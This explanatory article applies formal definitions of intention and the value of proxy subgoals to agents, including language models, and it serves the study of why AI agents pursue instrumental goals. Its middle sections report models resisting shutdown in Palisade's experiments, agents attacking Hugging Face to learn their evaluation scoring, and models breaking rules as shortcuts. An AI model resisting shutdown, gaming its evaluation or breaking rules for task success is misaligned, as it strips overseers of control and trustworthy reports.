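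In their first example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payment is worth 10 to Bob, the garage 2 and the car nothing. Burning the garage then leaves him 8 better off. If somebody were going to wreck the car anyway, he would still gain 8 by lighting the fire, so he would still do it. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, he would end up with 10 by leaving the garage alone and only 8 by burning it, so he wouldn't light the fire. Bob therefore intends to get the payment but doesn't intend to destroy the car.

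The formal definition compares the agent's policy π with some other policy π′ that it could have followed. Let Y be a set of outcomes. The agent intends the outcomes in Y if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y as it would be under π]

and if the inequality fails for every smaller set taken from Y. The second condition is what excludes Alice's car. Fixing the payment *and* the wrecked car would also persuade Bob to leave his garage alone, but fixing the payment is enough by itself.

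The definition uses sets because people often act for several reasons at once. Ward and colleagues imagine a donor who wants to help people, look generous and get a tax deduction, and who wouldn't donate for any one of these alone. Suppose each benefit is worth £40 to her and the donation costs £50, so donating leaves her £70 better off. If she were going to get one of the benefits anyway, she would still donate, because keeping her money would be worth only £40. If she were going to get two anyway, she wouldn't donate, because keeping her money would be worth £80. Each pair of benefits therefore passes the test, and each benefit belongs to a pair, so she intends all three. Donating also puts her on the charity's mailing list, but she doesn't intend that, because it belongs to no such pair.

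To account for luck, the full definition fixes outcomes only in particular *settings*, where a setting is one way that everything outside the agent's control could turn out. It also requires the set of settings to be as small as possible. Suppose a system recommends videos to maximise watching time, and the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. The system can't make her fall asleep, and on those nights the video would have kept playing no matter what the system had recommended. It therefore doesn't intend her to "watch" on those nights, though it does on the others.

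Much of this comes from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018). *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* uses nearly the same inequality to define which *variables* an agent intends to influence. A surgeon, for example, intends to influence whether the patient lives. For an *outcome* to be intended, it must also be the best one that could occur under the agent's policy. Ward and colleagues object that this gives the reverse of the right answer for the sleeping user. The best possible outcome for the system is that the user sleeps through hours of video, so under this definition the sleeping case is the only one where the system intends her to watch, though it is also the only one the system can't influence.

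Ward and colleagues prove that their own definition avoids this. If an agent intends an outcome, its decision is a cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. An old philosophical example shows why the agent's own model matters. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he nervously loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because in his model of the world the two were different people. Similarly, the courier doesn't intend to open the warehouse gate, because her model contains no camera.

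Lawyers have had to separate intended results from side effects for much longer. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) discusses a definition by the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, on which someone acts with the intention of bringing about X if she wants X, believes that her act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. Duff also offers a "test of failure": roughly, she intended X if she would have failed had X not happened. Bob's plan fails if the insurer refuses to pay, but not if Alice's car survives. Duff's test considers what follows if the outcome doesn't happen, whereas Ward and colleagues' test makes the outcome certain. The two usually agree, but Ward and colleagues' test is easier to use on a machine because we only have to watch what the machine does next.

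### Where incentive and intention differ

The path rule for incentives also applies to intention. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome of X only if a directed path runs from its decision through X to its utility. They also prove that for any diagram with such a path, the rules can be chosen so that the agent intends an outcome of X. The definitions of intention and incentive can still give different answers for the same case.

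Suppose the courier has only two roads to choose from. As before, the ring road gives her a 0.6 chance of arriving in time and its toll subtracts 0.2, so it is worth 0.4 to her. The other road is free and gives her a 0.3 chance, so she takes the ring road. There is an instrumental control incentive on the toll, because her expected utility would rise from 0.4 to 0.6 if she could take the ring road and pay what the other road costs. But she doesn't intend to pay the toll. If she had to pay it on either road, the other road would be worth 0.1, and she would still take the ring road. She does intend to arrive in time, because if the other road were sure to get her there in time whenever the ring road would, it would be worth 0.6 and she would take it.

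The incentive is present here because its definition covers anything that affects utility by way of the agent's choice, for better or worse, whereas intention covers only what counted in favour of the choice.

An agent can also have an intention without an incentive. Suppose a man drives to a store for milk, not knowing that it closed last week. He intends to get there, because in his model of the world being at the store leads to having milk, and he wouldn't drive if he could be there without driving. But a diagram of the real world has no path from being at the store to having milk, so he has no incentive to be there. We should look for incentives to find out what a well-informed and very capable agent would try to control, but we need intentions to explain what a fallible agent has just done.

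### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Because it is hard to find out what a neural network believes about cause and effect, Ward and colleagues give a second definition that uses only behaviour. If the agent changes its policy once we fix an outcome, it intended that outcome, subject to the same condition that no smaller set of outcomes would do. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent chooses the best available policy after every possible change to its environment, and prefers its actual policy to an alternative only when the actual policy is strictly better.

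No real system fully meets these conditions, and without them the behavioural definition is very permissive. A thermostat stops heating a room if something else keeps the room warm, so by this definition it intends the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition is this broad, and think it fits better the more a system behaves like a rational agent.

They first apply it to agents that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The agents play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and has to get a coin. In the standard version the coin is always at the right end, so an agent that pursues the coin behaves the same way as one that pursues the end of the level. When the researchers put the coin right in front of an agent trained on this version, the agent still ran to the end of the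 level, so by the behavioural test it had never intended to get the coin. Agents trained with the coin in many different places changed course when the coin moved, and stopped heading for the end when the coin was already in front of them. By the same test, they did intend to get the coin.

An experimenter can fix an outcome for a language model by stating in the prompt that it has already happened. Ward and colleagues recorded GPT-4's reply to a scenario, then added such a statement and got a second reply. If the meaning of the reply changed, they took this as evidence that the model had intended the outcome.

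- **Medical help.** A user thinks he is having a heart attack and asks whether to chew an aspirin. GPT-4 tells him to call the emergency number and not to treat himself. When he adds that an ambulance is on its way, it tells him to chew one unless he is allergic.
- **A word game.** Instructed to make the user say "banana", GPT-4 drops hints about a long yellow fruit. If the user mentions a banana first, it simply agrees that a banana is a good breakfast. If he mentions an apple, it carries on hinting.
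- **A subgoal.** In another version, the instructions add that the user will say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first steers him towards "monkey", and once he has said it, it moves on to "banana".

The apple is a useful control because it shows that GPT-4 doesn't abandon its hints whenever the user names a fruit. The third case comes closest to an instrumental goal, although the experimenters had told the model about the intermediate step and asked it to reason aloud. Each demonstration is a single conversation, and Ward and colleagues note that replies can depend on small details of the prompt. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) later used the same definition to build benchmarks of how consistent such intentions are.

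A fourth case shows how the method can mislead. A user asks GPT-4 to translate a French text that contains instructions for making an explosive, and it does. When he adds a sentence naming the explosive and saying he already knows how to make it, GPT-4 refuses. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. But the added sentence did more than fix the outcome, because it also named the explosive. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until then, as Louis hadn't recognised his uncle, or the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

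*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a more basic difficulty. Somebody has to decide which variables go into the diagram and what counts as wanting one of them, and the paper argues that these choices are negotiable even for a mouse looking for cheese. That seems right, but it matters less when the question is narrow. We don't need a complete theory of what mice want to test whether this mouse still runs down the left-hand passage when we move the cheese.

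### A procedure for testing means

Ward and colleagues' test distinguishes the outcomes an agent intends from side effects, but not means from ends. Bob intends to collect the insurance money whether he wants it for its own sake or to buy a boat. To find out whether an agent pursues E *as a means to G*, we also have to cut the link between E and G.

Suppose the courier stops at a filling station every morning and leaves with a full tank. Three explanations are possible, and the table shows what each predicts.

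| What we change | She wants fuel for the delivery | She just likes having a full tank | She stops to read the traffic board, and an attendant fills the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tank is full when she leaves the depot | Drives past | Drives past | Pulls in |
| The trip is so short that more fuel won't help | Drives past | Pulls in | Pulls in |
| A colleague has already delivered the parcel | Drives past | Pulls in | Drives past |

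No two columns are the same, so the three changes together identify the explanation. As a procedure:

1. Draw the diagram as the agent is likely to see it, and look for a path from the behaviour through E to G. If there is none, E can't be a means to G for this agent.
2. Make E happen anyway. If the behaviour carries on, E was probably a side effect.
3. Leave E as hard to get as before, but make it useless for G. If the behaviour stops now, E was a means to G. If it carries on, the agent wants E for its own sake or for some other purpose.
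4. Make a similar change that shouldn't matter, like the apple, to check that the agent isn't just reacting to being in a different situation.

Steps 2 and 3 can miss that an agent was pursuing E among other things, because the agent may carry on after a single change. The donor, for example, keeps donating when any one of her reasons disappears. Changing several things together addresses this problem.

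Investigators of real incidents usually can't rerun events, but sometimes one of these conditions was already met. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) infers that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored. It bases this on the fact that the agents attacked even though they could already produce the answers.

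### Why some models interfered with shutdown

Omohundro's robot stays switched on because it can't play chess when switched off. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies AI risks, reported that several language models had interfered with a mechanism for shutting them down. Here the behaviour is the interference, E is staying on, and G is finishing the task the user set.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls Palisade's study the most comprehensive of its kind. Palisade gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, and the models had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, the model saw a message saying that the next use of the command would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

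Palisade then added an instruction to the user's message telling the models to comply with a shutdown request. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the instruction made clear that it should comply even if this interfered with its task, and to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. According to Thorstad, they tested three leading models with a message that gave shutdown priority and explained that complying meant continuing to request the next problem. Resistance disappeared completely, even when the message said that the model would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

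A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, repeated both experiments using only OpenAI's o4-mini. With Palisade's instruction to allow shutdown, the model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of 1,000 runs in the original experiment. With instructions modelled on DeepMind's, it resisted in none of 100 runs. Because that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, it is good evidence that these instructions greatly reduce resistance, but weaker evidence that they always prevent it.

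Full compliance with the clarified instructions doesn't show that the models had no interest in staying on. Staying on still helps a model finish the problems, but the clarification changes what the user has asked for, and so probably what the model is trying to do. We would expect full compliance both from a model that had stayed on only in order to finish and from one that slightly liked staying on but cared more about following clear instructions.

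A better test, which applies step 3 of the procedure, is to order the shutdown after the model has handed in its answers, when staying on no longer helps with the task. The DeepMind researchers also ran this test, and all three models complied in every run. So in this environment, the models seem to have stayed on as a means to finishing their work. Palisade's researchers largely agree, and say they never claimed to have found a will to survive.

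That is still an instrumental goal, and it is the one Omohundro described. The experiments are evidence against the idea that these models value staying on for its own sake. This distinction matters for control, because a user can remove the reason to resist shutdown by giving shutdown priority over the task or by assigning a task that ends. But the reason returns with every new task that a shutdown would interrupt, and users can only give instructions about situations they have thought of.

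Thorstad doubts that we can learn much from the results about more dangerous systems. Nobody in Palisade's experiment risked significant harm, it used a single task, and most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from Grok 4. He also finds it unsurprising that models told to finish a task try to finish it. These are good reasons not to generalise from the percentages, but they don't affect the narrower question of why the models behaved as they did. For that question, the comparison between conditions matters more than the rate in any one of them.

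*Propensity Inference* (2026) takes this approach from the start. It recommends varying features of the environment that make a forbidden action more or less useful, such as whether the model is under threat, and seeing how the model's behaviour changes. This reveals much more about the cause than counting incidents in a scenario designed to produce them. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) uses a test in which a small model chooses between "keep" and "stop". It counts choosing "keep" as avoiding shutdown, but does not treat this as proof of a motive or an intention.

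*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives a further reason for caution with language models: we can usually guess what an animal wants, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations, but we have no such list for a language model. In conversation there is also little difference between what a model does and what it says, so we can't easily check one against the other. Models that use tools and carry out tasks provide more evidence.

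*Instrumental Choices* (2026) studies models of that kind in realistic tasks where breaking a rule provides a shortcut. Making the shortcut more useful, or necessary for success, increased rule-breaking more than raising the stakes or telling the model that its existence was at risk. We should expect this if the models broke rules as a means to finishing their tasks. The study found no direct evidence that the models were planning coherently against their users' interests, and a model can take a useful shortcut without any such plan.

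## Deciding when a proxy goal gives a better chance than aiming at the goal itself

The test for promotion assumes that the subgoal happens. But an agent who aims at a subgoal may never reach it, and may waste time trying. So a subgoal can be a bad thing to aim at even if reaching it would help achieve the goal.

Suppose the courier now has to find her way without a map through a town she doesn't know. If she aims at the deadline itself, judging every turn by whether it will get her to the customer before noon, she arrives in time on 30% of mornings. The dispatcher again suggests a simpler aim, getting onto the ring road and following it. When she tries this, she finds the ring road on 80% of mornings and arrives in time on 60% of those. When she doesn't find it, she has usually lost so much time that her chance of arriving in time is only 5%.

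### The break-even condition

Let X be the event that she reaches the ring road. On a morning when she aims at X, she either reaches it or misses it, so by the rule for total probability

P(G | aim at X) = P(reach X) × P(G | reach X) + P(miss X) × P(G | miss X)

where every probability on the right is for mornings when she is aiming at X. The proxy is the better aim if this sum is greater than P(G | aim at G). For the courier it is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.49, so she does much better by forgetting about the deadline and looking for the ring road.

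People who build agents often rely on this simple condition without writing it as a formula. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) bases its system on the principle, stated in words, that making meaningful milestones more likely helps when the final goal is hard to reach directly. The formula also accounts for how often the milestones lead to the goal and how much is lost when an attempt fails.

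Rearranging it separates what she stands to win from what she stands to lose:

gain = P(reach X) × [P(G | reach X) − P(G | aim at G)] − P(miss X) × [P(G | aim at G) − P(G | miss X)]

The courier's gain is 0.8 × 0.30 − 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.19. The second bracket, 0.25, is how much a failed attempt lowers her chance of achieving G. If she could give up on the ring road and be no worse off than when she started, that bracket would be 0, and the proxy would be worth trying whenever P(G | reach X) was above 0.30, however small her chance of reaching the road.

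P(G | reach X) is the *precision* of the proxy, the share of proxy outcomes that are good outcomes. With the other numbers fixed, aiming at the proxy gives the courier the same chance of success as aiming at the goal itself when the precision is (0.30 − 0.01)/0.8 = 0.3625. The table changes one number at a time.

| | Reaches ring road | Precision | Success after missing it | Aiming at ring road | Aiming at deadline |
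|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The courier | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Less precise proxy | 0.80 | 0.3625 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Ring road harder to find | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| A miss costs nothing | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| More able courier | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

The last row describes a courier who knows the town and arrives in time on 70% of mornings when she just tries to. Aiming for the ring road would lower her chance, even if knowing the town also made her better at finding it. The chance of success from aiming at X is a weighted average of the chances after reaching X and after missing it, so it can't exceed the larger of the two, which here is 0.60. If a proxy's precision is below the success rate an agent can already achieve, the proxy is worth pursuing only in the unusual case where missing it gives a better chance than a direct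 attempt.

The precision used in the formula should be that of somebody who is actually trying to reach X, and it tends to fall as she tries harder. The map of routes also gave a figure of 0.6, but that was for ring-road routes picked at random. A courier whose only aim is to reach the ring road will join it at the nearest junction, and if traffic there is bad, her precision might be 0.35. The proxy would then give her a 0.29 chance of meeting the deadline, slightly less than if she aimed at the deadline itself.

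When the task repeats, the simplest way to estimate the two chances of success is to try both aims and count the successes. The courier needs a fair number of mornings to do this. With 100 mornings for each aim, the difference between 0.49 and 0.30 is almost three times its standard error, but with 20 for each it is little more than one standard error and could easily be luck.

### Why an unlimited planner gains nothing

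Now imagine a courier who can work out, for every policy open to her, the exact chance that it gets her there before noon, and who can do this instantly. "Head for the ring road and follow it" is one of those policies. Her best policy is at least as good as any particular one, so

max P(G | π) ≥ P(G | aim at X)

where the maximum is over all policies π. If the ring road is the best way, she will take it, but only because she has worked out that it gets her there in time, and she will leave it as soon as another road becomes better. It is a step in her plan and never has to stand in for the deadline.

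This argument assumes that an agent's goal affects the outcome only through her actions. If other people can see her goal, having a different one may help even a perfect planner, as in Bostrom's example of promise-keeping.

For everyone else, "aiming at G" means trying to work out what leads to G and acting on it. The courier's 0.30 measures how well she does that in a strange town, which may contain far better routes that she doesn't find. A proxy can help by replacing a problem she solves badly with one she solves well. The same advice can therefore be good for a beginner and bad for an expert, and a proxy that once helped can become a hindrance as the agent improves.

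### How much searching a subgoal saves

Planning quickly gets harder as the goal gets further away. If a planner has ten choices at every step and the goal is ten steps away, there are 10¹⁰ sequences to check. If the planner knows of a place halfway along a good route, it can search for a way to that place and then for a way from there to the goal. Each search covers 10⁵ five-step sequences, so the total is 2 × 10⁵, which is 50,000 times less work.

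Chan, Roberts and Nau (2025), in *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning*, give a general formula for how much subgoals can shorten a search. With b choices at each step and a goal d steps away, searching outwards from the start takes time proportional to b^d. With k evenly spaced subgoals, counting the goal itself as the last, the time falls to k × b^(d/k) in what they call the ideal best case. For a goal twenty steps away with ten choices at each step, four intermediate subgoals reduce the number of sequences to search from 10²⁰ to 5 × 10⁴. Even if the planner tried a million wrong sets of subgoals first, searching as many sequences for each, it would still do about two billion times less work than without subgoals.

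We can put these savings into the break-even condition. Suppose only one of the 10¹⁰ routes gets the courier there in time, and her navigation computer can check 200,000 routes before she leaves. A direct search then has a 1 in 50,000 chance of finding the right route. If someone tells her a halfway point that is on that route, the computer will certainly find the route. She should therefore use the halfway point as a proxy goal even if the tip is very unreliable, as long as its chance of being right is better than 1 in 50,000.

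That conclusion depends on good routes being rare. If one route in a hundred arrived in time, the computer would find one almost at once without help, and a wrong tip would only slow the search. Subgoals save the most work on long problems with few solutions.

If subgoals stay a fixed distance apart, their number grows with the length of the problem, but each search stays the same size. With ten choices a step and a subgoal every two steps, a ten-step problem takes 5 × 100 = 500 checks and a twenty-step problem takes 1,000. Doubling the length of the problem therefore doubles the number of checks, whereas without subgoals it would square the number. *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* shows that planning in outline first and filling in the details later can reduce an exponential search to a linear one in this way. It also identifies the assumptions this requires and notes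 that they are hard to guarantee in general.

A nearby goal is quicker to search for, and the distance to it is easier to estimate. Route-finding programs often estimate the remaining distance as a straight line, which ignores every obstacle in between. A short stretch usually has fewer obstacles, so the estimate is less likely to send the program the wrong way.

### Landmarks

All this assumes that the planner has a good subgoal to start with. One place to look is among the things that every successful plan must include. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (2011) calls these landmarks, and defines them as facts that must be true at some point during any plan that solves the problem. If driving is the only way to get to the store for milk, then being in the car is a landmark. A planner that aims at a landmark doesn't rule out any solution by doing so, whereas most proxies rule out some. (If a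 problem can't be solved at all, every fact is trivially a landmark, so finding plenty of them is no sign that a solution exists.)

For a landmark, P(G | miss X) is 0, because nobody reaches the goal without it. But somebody who aims straight at the goal has to pass through the landmark too. So the condition becomes a comparison of two products:

P(reach X | aim at X) × P(G | X, aim at X) > P(reach X | aim at G) × P(G | X, aim at G)

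Aiming at the landmark usually raises the probability of reaching it. It may lower the probability of then reaching the goal, because a planner that considers only the landmark can reach it in a state that makes the goal harder to achieve. For example, if you need to drive to buy milk, the quickest way to get into the car is to leave without picking up your wallet, but if the front door locks behind you, you can't go back for it and can't buy the milk. Suppose that aiming at the car gets you into it with probability 0.9 and you then get milk with probability 0.5, while aiming at the milk gets you into the car with probability 0.6 and you then get milk with probability 0.8. Aiming at the milk is better, at 0.48 against 0.45, even though you can't get milk without the car.

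Chan and colleagues identify this short-sightedness as the main weakness of working through landmarks in sequence. Even when a safe solution exists, the method may choose a landmark it can't reach, or reach one from which the goal is no longer possible. An earlier remedy was a safety net: if the planner can't reach its chosen landmark, it goes back to aiming at the final goal. Chan and colleagues blend the two aims instead. Their program, LAMP, estimates how good each action is by simulating many possible futures, and picks the action with the highest

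α × (score for reaching the next landmark) + (1 − α) × (score for reaching the final goal)

LAMP uses only the landmark score when α is 1 and only the goal score when α is 0. If one action scores 0.9 for the landmark and 0.3 for the goal, and another scores 0.5 and 0.6, LAMP ranks the first higher when α is above 3/7, or about 0.43.

LAMP did significantly better than the same planning method without landmarks on five of six standard test problems. The best value of α varied from problem to problem, so no single balance was best for all of them. Landmarks tended to help more the fewer simulations the program could run, as we would expect if they make up for limited planning.

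To find landmarks when actions have uncertain results, LAMP first replaces each such action with several deterministic ones, one for each possible result, so the planner can choose which result occurs. Any fact that every plan needs in this simplified problem must also hold in every successful run of the original problem, so LAMP can use existing methods for finding landmarks in problems without chance.

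Knowing everything the solution must contain isn't always enough to reach it. The solved state of a Rubik's Cube divides naturally into subgoals, one for putting each piece in its place. But Korf (1985) observed that every known method for solving even the 2 × 2 × 2 version has to disturb pieces already placed. A solver that refused to undo finished subgoals would get stuck. Drexler, Seipp and Geffner (2024), in *Expressing and Exploiting Subgoal Structure in Classical Planning Using Sketches*, note that a family of planning algorithms still fails when a goal's parts can't easily be achieved one after another, or when some part is too hard by itself. The paper uses a special language to describe finer ways of dividing up the problem.

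### Bottlenecks and options

Reinforcement learning programs often have to discover their own subgoals. One common approach is to look for *bottlenecks*, which are states that many routes from one region to another pass through, such as the doorway between two rooms. A bottleneck is weaker than a landmark because some routes may avoid it, for example by going through a window, but a program can detect it from experience without proving anything about every possible plan.

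An agent with a useful subgoal can turn pursuing it into a single choice, called an *option*. Chan and colleagues describe an option as having three parts: the states in which the agent may start it, a policy to follow, and a rule for when to stop. The courier might be able to start her option anywhere in town, follow the signs, and stop when she reaches the ring road. She can then plan her morning as "get to the ring road, then drive round to the customer", which is two steps instead of perhaps thirty turnings.

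The stopping rule matters a lot. If an option ends only at the ring road, the courier stays in a traffic jam that she would otherwise have turned out of. If she can also stop when the signs run out or the traffic slows, she loses less time on a failed attempt, which raises P(G | miss X).

### Giving a limited agent a different goal

Most of these methods keep the final goal and add subgoals to it. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, asked whether a designer might do better by giving an agent a different goal. They separated the designer's reward, which measures what the designer wants, from the internal reward, which the agent tries to maximise. They searched for the internal reward that led the agent to score highest on the designer's reward.

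Their agent is a simulated bird that looks for worms on a grid of three dead-end corridors. There is always one worm, at the end of one of the corridors. When the bird eats it, another appears at one of the other two ends. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible, so the designer's reward is 1 for each worm and 0 otherwise. The internal reward could also include a bonus for novelty:

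1 − 1/c

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. Repeating an action after two steps earns 0.5, and after ten steps 0.9.

In the first experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. From some places it had to look eight steps ahead to find any reward. A bird that could look that far did as well as possible with the designer's reward, and the novelty bonus didn't help it. A bird that couldn't look ahead at all moved at random whatever its reward was. For birds that could look some steps ahead but fewer than eight, the best internal reward helped a great deal. In some cases, a bird with this reward did at least as well as a bird that had the designer's reward and could look two steps further.

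In the second experiment, the bird could plan any number of steps ahead, but it couldn't see the worm until it reached the worm's location, and it couldn't remember which corridors it had already checked. Sorg and colleagues measured the average number of worms per step over 200,000 steps, in 200 trials.

| Agent | Worms per step | Steps per worm, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.0060 | 170 |
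| Designer's reward | 0.0000086 | 116,000 |
| Best internal reward | 0.0745 | 13 |
| Remembers where it has looked | 0.1153 | 9 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. It probably settled into a routine based on a wrong model of where worms appear, whereas a random bird keeps wandering into new places. The best internal reward gave novelty, meaning doing things the bird hadn't done lately, almost seven times the weight of eating. The bird with that reward ate almost two-thirds as many worms as the bird with a proper memory.

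Which goal helped depended on the bird's limitation. In a third experiment, the bird couldn't tell two squares of a dark room apart. With the designer's reward, it kept entering and leaving on the same side, expecting that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best internal reward penalised it for entering places where its predictions were poor, so it took the long way round and ate 0.0895 worms per step instead of 0.0138. A bird that avoided the room could eat at most 0.0903. When a strong fan replaced the dark room, the same internal reward scored 0.0782, compared with 0.0335 for the designer's reward.

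These worlds are tiny, and Sorg and colleagues chose the possible rewards with each limitation in mind. They found the best reward by simulating many birds in the same world, so they did in advance the planning that the bird couldn't do. This is worthwhile when one reward can serve for a long time or in several places, as it did with the fan. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) reduces the need for advance work with a method that adjusts the reward while the agent is running.

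Sorg and colleagues only conjecture that an unlimited agent would gain nothing from a different reward. The inequality for the unlimited courier proves this for any agent that can find its best policy. Their experiments are more useful for what they show about agents in between, which include every real agent.

### Subgoals in language-model agents

Language-model agents often fail on long tasks in ways that subgoals should help with. Wang and colleagues studied agents that carry out tasks on websites, such as finding an order in a shop's records. For the models they analysed, 42% to 49% of failures came from getting stuck partway, often by repeating the same few actions. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a checklist of subgoals for each task, and had the agent check at every step which ones it had completed.

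Wang and colleagues found that this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate from 23.0% to 32.1% on a benchmark of 165 tasks. Success rose from 30% to 50% on GitLab, a site for managing code, and from 13.3% to 28.9% on a shopping site. On Reddit it fell from 31.6% to 26.3%, a difference of one task out of 19. The agent with the checklist also reviewed its progress at each step, which might have helped even without subgoals, so the result is clearer evidence for the combination than for subgoals alone.

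They also measured how well the checklists predicted success, using attempts by a smaller model they had trained. When this model completed every subgoal, it succeeded at the task 79% of the time. But 40% of its successes came on attempts where it had missed at least one subgoal. These successes belong to the second term of the break-even condition, P(miss X) × P(G | miss X), so counting only the attempts that completed the checklist would badly underestimate the model's success rate. Partial progress also predicted success. In a random pair of one successful and one failed attempt, the successful one had completed a larger share of its subgoals about 84% of the time, counting ties as half.

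The number of subgoals can matter as much as their quality. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) tests a planner that follows instructions in ordinary language. In one environment, its success rate was 0% with one subgoal, 18% with two, 40% with three, 70% with four and 78% with five, and it stayed between 74% and 84% with six to ten. Once the subgoals are close enough together for the planner to get from one to the next, adding more helps little.

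A capable planner may not need to work in short stretches. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) compares language-model agents that plan one step at a time with agents that plan the whole task and revise the plan only when necessary. The agents answered questions by looking things up with software tools. Planning step by step was not consistently more accurate, even when the tasks were more complex or the tools less reliable, and it used substantially more text. The paper suggests that step-by-step planning may still be better in more exploratory or uncertain settings.

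These agents only loosely resemble the more able courier, because a plan for the whole task can contain subgoals too. The results suggest that developers should test a checklist again whenever they change the model. The new model may succeed more often on its own than by following a checklist written for a predecessor that used to get stuck.

### Handing the task to a later self

According to some writers on AI alignment, subgoals help a planner when no obvious action achieves the goal now. They let you pass the task to someone better placed to finish it, usually yourself a little later. For example, looking up from your phone as you walk through a building lets your later self see the door handle and open the door. On this account, a good subgoal leaves whoever takes over closer to the goal or better able to approach it.

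On this account, all the familiar convergent goals are ways of producing more or better planners with the same goal. Survival keeps a planner in existence, goal protection ensures that the later planner still shares the goal, and acquiring resources or knowledge gives that planner more to work with.

The obvious objection is that this claim is true by definition. The framework's definition of a planner covers almost anything that behaves as if it were planning, including a bundle of rules of thumb, and its definition of planning includes carrying out the plan. With definitions that broad, whatever helps an agent will count as better planning. The framework's proponents accept this, and reply that they are offering a way to study agency, not a discovery, and that more detailed lists of convergent goals remain useful alongside it. Others have objected that the framework puts planning first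 for no good reason, since one could equally say that better planning serves the goal of acquiring resources by letting an agent use resources that it couldn't use before.

The reply is fair, but the courier can't use a framework that fits every subgoal to choose between them. She can use the break-even condition, because it defines "better placed" in a way that rules some subgoals out. Her later self on the ring road is better placed than she is now if the ring road's precision is higher than her chance of success from aiming directly at the deadline. This holds for the new courier (0.60 against 0.30) but not for the able one (0.60 against 0.70). The condition also accounts for the mornings when the handover fails.

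A planner that always kept improving its position instead of acting on its goal would never reach it. Defenders of the account answer that a planner should take any obvious action that leads directly to the goal, and improve its position only when there isn't one. In practice, people don't always notice when such an action becomes available, and may go on earning money or reading textbooks long after they could have started on the goal itself.

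## Measuring which good outcomes a proxy rules out

A proxy's *coverage* is the share of good outcomes that are also proxy outcomes, or P(X | G). The dispatcher can use it to work out how many good routes the courier gives up by keeping to the ring road. Precision, the share of proxy outcomes that are good, doesn't measure this loss. On the original map, ten routes arrive before noon and three of them use the ring road, so coverage is 0.3 and the courier gives up seven good routes.

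Narrowing a proxy often raises its precision and lowers its coverage. If the dispatcher names one ring-road route that arrives in time, precision rises to 1 and coverage falls to 0.1. Landmarks are attractive because every successful plan contains them, so their coverage is 1. The checklists that Wang and colleagues gave to language-model agents had a precision of 0.79 and a coverage of 0.60.

### What the lost outcomes cost

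Suppose that roadworks close each route with probability 0.5 every morning, independently of the others, and that a courier who picks a closed route is late. On the map with twenty routes, one courier picks a route at random. Another uses live traffic data to find an open route that would get them there on time, whenever there is one.

| Chance of arriving in time | Any route | Ring road only |
|---|---|---|
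| Picks at random | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Has live traffic data | 0.999 | 0.875 |

Keeping to the ring road helps the courier who picks a route at random, because fewer than half of the fifteen routes she gives up would get her there in time even if they were open. It hurts the courier with traffic data, who would never have taken the late routes and so loses only good ones. She fails only if all her good routes are closed, and cutting them from ten to three raises the probability of that from 1/1,024 to 1/8.

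Coverage counts all good outcomes equally, which can hide most of the loss from following a proxy. Suppose the roads are open again and the customer pays 1 for a delivery before noon, but pays 2 if the courier takes the quickest of the ten good routes. If that route avoids the ring road, a courier who always finds the best route earns 2 with a free choice and 1 on the ring road. The random courier still does slightly better on the ring road, averaging 0.6 against 0.55. If the quickest route uses the ring road, the courier who always finds the best route loses nothing by keeping to it. Coverage is 0.3 in both cases. For a capable agent, the difference between the best outcome available and the best outcome the proxy allows is a more useful measure. Even that measure is optimistic, since it assumes the courier still cares about the pay when choosing among ring-road routes.

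### Solving each part well and the whole badly

Dividing a task into subtasks can also rule out good outcomes. Thomas Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* describes a method in which a programmer splits a task into subtasks and a program learns a policy for each. The split may exclude the best policy for the whole task. A policy is *hierarchically optimal* if it is the best of those that the split allows. Dietterich's method aims for a weaker property, *recursive optimality*, which requires only that each subtask's policy be the best given the policies for the subtasks below it.

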